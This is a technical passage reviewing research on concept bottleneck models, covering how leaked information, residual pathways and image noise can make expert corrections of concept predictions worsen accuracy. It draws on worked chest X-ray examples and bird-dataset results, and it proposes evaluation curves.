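Suppose a chest X-ray model has no concept for pneumothorax. It gives edema a score of 0.1 on healthy films, 0.3 on films with only a pneumothorax and 0.9 on films with edema, and its head predicts a finding whenever the score is above 0.2. The model therefore correctly predicts a finding on a film with only a pneumothorax. If a radiologist then confirms that there is no edema, the score changes from 0.3 to 0 and the model wrongly predicts "no finding". The correction is accurate, but it removes the only information the head had about the pneumothorax.

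Havasi and colleagues tested how this kind of leakage affects corrections on two datasets. One was the CUB birds dataset, with 112 concepts. The other has 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", that justify an early warning score for hospital patients. The table gives the bird results, and its second column shows how often a model predicted every concept of an image correctly.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right | Effect of corrections |
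|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% | Accuracy rises |
| Soft, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% | Accuracy falls |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | Accuracy falls |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | Accuracy rises |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the image and the earlier concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% | Accuracy rises |

The joint model was trained with very little weight on concept accuracy. It gets every concept right for only one image in a thousand, yet it identifies 82% of the birds, so its concept scores must encode the species in some other way, and correcting them erases that information.

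The independent and sequential models are a cleaner comparison because both train the concept predictor without the target loss, so training can't use that loss to make the concept scores encode the species. Only the independent model trains its head on true concepts, and corrections help that model but harm the sequential one.

Havasi and colleagues attribute the falling curves to the loss of leaked information when concepts are corrected. This can only be part of the explanation. Both concept sets are complete, so a head given fully corrected concepts has all the information it needs. If it still fails, it must have learned a rule that works for soft scores but not for zeros and ones.

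Percentile substitutes can cause a similar problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used them in a post-hoc CBM, setting a concept's score to its 95th percentile to mark the concept as present. If the score for a concept as rare as "pleural other" ranks films perfectly, every film with the finding scores above that percentile, so confirming the finding lowers its score. To use invented numbers, if a film scores 2.4, the 95th percentile is 1.1 and the head's weight is 1.5, the logit drops by about 2 even though the radiologist agrees with the model.

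Value mismatch could plausibly explain the flat and falling curves of post-hoc CBMs, although Havasi and colleagues did not test any post-hoc CBMs. A post-hoc CBM trains its head on the outputs of probes, much as sequential training does. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained post-hoc CBMs with the full-intervention loss, which gives the head true concept values, the models responded better to corrections, as we would expect if value mismatch were the cause.

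Post-hoc concept scores can also carry a lot of information besides the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a post-hoc CBM on CUB that identified 69.0% of the birds, compared with 71.0% for a jointly trained CBM. Its mean concept AUROC was only 63.2%, where 50% is chance, while the jointly trained model's was 89.8%. They count the post-hoc CBM among the models that do not leak, but theirs had 112 concept directions in a layer of 112 units, which is enough for the scores to determine everything in the layer. Correcting all the scores replaces that information with percentiles.

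The same researchers also tested jointly trained CBMs whose heads take logits, again with percentile substitutes. On the bird and animal datasets with incomplete concepts, correcting more concepts made these models less accurate.

Laguna and colleagues' results on MIMIC-CXR count against this explanation. Independent, sequential and joint CBMs had comparable intervention results, so training a head on soft scores is not enough to spoil corrections there. The post-hoc CBM also had weaker concept scores and probably far fewer labelled X-rays, and either could have made its head worse.

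Two checks would help identify the cause. The first is to keep a post-hoc CBM's probes fixed, retrain its head on true concept values, and see whether the intervention curve now rises. The second is to overwrite only the concepts that the model already predicts correctly. These overwrites correct no mistakes, so any drop in accuracy comes from the change in the concepts' numerical values.

### A residual that no longer fits the concept

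PCBM-h fits its residual to the errors the concept head leaves. Suppose the edema score is too high on films that show a tube, which wrongly adds 1.2 to the logit. The residual can learn to subtract 1.2 on those films. If a film shows a tube and a pneumothorax but no edema, and everything else adds 0.8, the logit is 0.8 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the model correctly predicts a finding.

The radiologist corrects edema to "absent". This removes the 1.2 that edema had mistakenly added to the logit, but the residual still subtracts the 1.2 that offset it. The logit falls to −0.4 and the prediction becomes wrong. Without the residual, the same correction would have lowered the logit from 2.0 to 0.8 and the prediction would have stayed correct.

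Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the rise in average loss after a set of corrections, so it is intervenability with the sign reversed. Endpoint harm is the rise after a person corrects every concept, and partial harm is the rise after they correct only some. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few people will check hundreds of concepts.

Correcting some concepts can make a prediction worse even when correcting all of them does not, and this can happen even without a residual. Suppose a head adds twice the score of one concept and subtracts twice the score of another. A film shows neither concept, but the model scores both at 0.8, so the two errors cancel. Correcting only the first concept makes the logit 1.6 too low, and correcting the second as well restores it.

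### The theorem

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. In their main theoretical result, Verghese and colleagues construct a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency approximately, but in which correcting a concept to its true value can still increase the loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

Their construction is abstract, but a chest example can stand in for it. Edema (C) and pneumothorax (U) are independent, and each is present in half of all films. Only edema is a named concept. The target is a severity score that adds 1 for edema and b for a pneumothorax, with b greater than 1:

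Y = C + bU

The concept predictor gets edema wrong with probability p < 1/2. The residual Z is 0 if the predicted edema value equals the true pneumothorax value, and 1 otherwise. The residual alone therefore carries no information about pneumothorax, but the head can compute the pneumothorax value from the residual and the predicted edema value together, and then compute the severity score.

Let b = 3, and take a film with edema and no pneumothorax, on which the model has missed the edema.

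| | Edema value in the head's input | Residual | Pneumothorax value the head infers | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 (same) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 (same) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Correcting the edema value makes the inference about the pneumothorax wrong, because the residual still describes a match with the old edema value. The prediction error grows from 1 to 3.

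This happens on every film where the concept predictor was wrong, and nothing changes on the others. The average squared error therefore rises from p to b²p. With p = 0.1 and b = 3, it goes from 0.1 to 0.9. Since b can be any number above 1, the harm has no upper limit.

The proof assumes that the residual stays fixed during the correction and that the head is the best one for uncorrected inputs, with its predictions rounded to the possible scores. Without the rounding, the harm is slightly larger. The harm has to be measured in squared error because the same films are wrong before and after the correction, so an accuracy curve would be flat.

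The unlimited harm also depends on the units of the target. If we rescale the severity score to run from 0 to 1, the harm in this construction becomes p(b − 1)/(b + 1), which is always less than p. The model falls short of sufficiency by the entropy of the concept error, which is 0.47 bits out of 1 when p = 0.1. To bring the shortfall below 0.01 bits, the concept predictor must be wrong on fewer than one film in a thousand, and the rescaled harm is then below 0.001. So the example does not show that a nearly sufficient model can have large harm on a target with a fixed range.

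The two conditions have a more basic weakness. If the residual encoded only whether the film shows a pneumothorax, so that Z = U, correcting edema would reduce the average squared error from p to 0. This harmless residual meets sufficiency exactly, but it misses localisation by as many bits as the harmful residual misses sufficiency. In this example, the size of the shortfall therefore does not distinguish a residual that makes corrections useful from one that makes them harmful.

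Retraining only the head would not repair the harmful model. In the example, even the best head has an average squared error of 0.81 when given the true edema value and the old residual. The full-intervention loss also trains the layers that produce the residual, so it can move the model towards the harmless version.

### Harm along the way

The full-intervention loss acts only on the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues add a loss for the states before it. At each training step, they pick a random set of concepts to correct, choose one more at random, and penalise any increase in loss that the additional correction causes:

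L_mono = E[ max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it) ]

This monotonicity loss changes the head and the residual but not the concept predictions. Without that restriction, the model could lower the loss by predicting the concepts less accurately, and concept error did increase in the experiments.

The tests of both losses used hybrid CBMs and started with synthetic data. The models had five named concepts, while the target also depended on 2 to 15 unnamed ones. With only five named concepts, the loss could be measured in all 32 correction states and along all 120 orders of correction. Without either training loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The full-intervention loss removed the harm from correcting all five concepts, but correcting only some of them could still cause harm. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced the largest of these partial harms by up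 to 99.7%. At moderate settings, task accuracy changed by at most 0.043 percentage points.

The CUB experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts drawn from the 312 original attributes. Three hybrid CBMs were trained on each set, and the concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders.

- Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average cross-entropy by 0.0198.
- With the full-intervention loss, it lowered the cross-entropy by 0.0019. Partial harm still reached 0.0054 on average at its worst point, and 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful state.
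- With both losses, the worst partial harm fell to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%.

Accuracy before correction was about 78% in all three cases.

Harm increased with incompleteness, which Verghese and colleagues measured by how poorly a linear classifier predicts the species from the true values of the 50 concepts. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 0.13 standard deviations more endpoint harm, 0.08 more partial harm and 0.19 more harmful orders. In the synthetic data, giving the unnamed concepts more influence on the target was also associated with more endpoint harm and more harmful orders, but not with higher maximum partial harm. Their explanation is that a head with incomplete concepts has to rely on combinations of concepts and residual, and a correction changes only the concept part of each combination.

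The bird experiment is good evidence that harm partway through a sequence of corrections is common, but it does not show that the harm is large. An order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point exceeds the starting loss by more than 0.00000001, so the share of harmful orders can be high even when the increases are small. An increase of 0.0054, for example, would lower the probability of the right species from 0.600 to about 0.597.

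With the full-intervention loss, supplying all 50 concept values improved the cross-entropy by only 0.0019, although the predicted concepts were far from perfect, so these models hardly use their concepts. The monotonicity loss can't correct this, because a head that ignores the concept units never gets worse when someone corrects them and therefore incurs no penalty. A low harm figure is a good sign only if corrections also improve the predictions.

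Another drawback of the loss is that it penalises increases in prediction loss on individual images. Suppose a film's only abnormality is a pneumothorax, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the film is abnormal. Confirming that there is no edema should lower this, say to 0.5, because edema was one way the film could have been abnormal. The prediction loss on this film then rises from 0.51 to 0.69, although the new probability is the correct response to true information. If a head gives correct probabilities, true information can raise its prediction loss on particular images but not on average. Penalising every such increase therefore pushes the head to respond less than it should.

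### When the image itself has changed

The damage can also come from the image. Suppose a radiologist corrects all the concepts for a film, giving a PCBM-h a concept logit of +0.7. The residual is +0.4 on a clean copy of the film but −2.0 on a noisy copy, because the network was never trained on such noise. The model therefore predicts the finding only on the clean copy, while a post-hoc CBM without the residual would be right on both.

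Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They trained eight kinds of concept-based model on clean images and then corrected concepts on images in which up to 10% of the pixel values had been turned black or white. The fully corrected CBMs reached the same accuracy on clean and noisy images. The CEM, whose concept vectors still carry image information after a correction, ended with much lower accuracy on the noisy ones. This is because, as plots of its internal representations show, clean and noisy images form separate clusters that stay separate after every correction.

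Even light noise can sharply reduce accuracy. With 22 bird concepts and before any correction, the CEM identified 74.4% of clean images, but only 24.1% when 5% of the pixels were corrupted.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds an image-dependent residual to each:

vector for concept i = fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) × residual from the image

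Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, and H is its entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the residual disappears. At 0.95, about 71% of the residual remains. This design is based on the observation that the CEM's concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images. Training also includes a loss on predictions made from only the true concepts and fixed vectors, so the head learns to predict without the residual.

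On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the CEM, at worst about 2 points lower. On noisy images, it responded much better to corrections, improving on the CEM by up to about 48% on the animal dataset with nine concepts. It was also the only model with a residual or image-dependent vectors that was usually more accurate than a classifier using only the supplied concepts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of the curve on CelebA, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to noisy concept labels.

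The advantage extended to other changes in the images. On bird and animal images shrunk to a quarter of their size, the fully corrected MixCEM led the CEM by up to about 20 points. In another test, the training photographs of each bird species shared a type of background, and the test photographs had different ones. With incomplete concepts, the fully corrected MixCEM led IntCEM, a version of the CEM trained on interventions, by more than 10 points. But with complete concepts and no corrections, ordinary CBMs and hybrid CBMs did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds.

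The scaling protects a prediction only if the model becomes uncertain when the image changes. Films from an unfamiliar scanner might produce confident but wrong concept predictions, and the residual would then keep most of its weight. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that nobody can correct a concept on an image too degraded for an expert to read.

A different way to contain the damage is to restrict what the image can contribute. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, built models that learn a short list of formulas for computing the target from the concepts. A selector network reads the input and picks a formula. They compared these with LICEM, an earlier model that writes a new linear formula for each input:

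ŷ = w(x) · ĉ + b(x)

A correction replaces ĉ, but the weights w(x) and the constant b(x) still come from the input, so noise that corrupts the input also corrupts them.

De Santis and colleagues tested this on four regression tasks, such as predicting the horizontal position of a pendulum. They replaced each input with an equal mixture of the input and random noise. Without corrections, LICEM's average error was around 100, compared with less than 2 on clean inputs, and its accuracy recovered poorly even when every concept was corrected. Models with a short list of formulas recovered when those formulas were correct, whether the researchers supplied them or an automatic search found them.

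The selector is still a residual pathway, and noise can make it choose the wrong formula. But with two formulas, a fully corrected model can give only two answers for any set of concept values, whatever the input, whereas LICEM's answers are not limited in this way. The test also favoured models that could express the true rule, since the researchers knew the exact formula for each task. No such formula exists for naming a bird, so the recovery may be less complete there.

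### Curves that would reveal the damage

An evaluator should plot performance after partial corrections, and should show more than the average over random orders. Thirteen chest concepts give 8,192 possible sets of corrections. For a post-hoc CBM or PCBM-h, each set needs only another pass through a small head, so the evaluator can try them all. She can then plot the average and worst results for each number of corrections. She should also plot results for the order radiologists would actually follow, which may do better or worse than the average.

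A second plot should show, for each number of corrections, the share of films whose prediction changed from wrong to right and the share that changed from right to wrong. On the roughly 5,400 test films from MIMIC-CXR, a radiologist would want to know whether a gain of one percentage point came from fixing 54 predictions and breaking none, or from fixing 354 and breaking 300.

Some broken cases are unavoidable, as the film with the pneumothorax showed. To estimate how many, the evaluator can give the same true values to a classifier trained on concepts alone and count how often its predictions go from right to wrong. She should also count separately the broken cases in which the supplied value only confirmed the model's concept prediction, since these point to a mismatch of values.

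Finally, the evaluator should repeat the curves on films that differ from the training data. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from different hospitals but use the same fourteen labels, so she can train on one and correct concepts on the other. She can also add noise to the films or lower their resolution. If a residual model's curve on these films ends higher with the residual held at its average than with the residual allowed to vary, the residual is making the corrected predictions worse.
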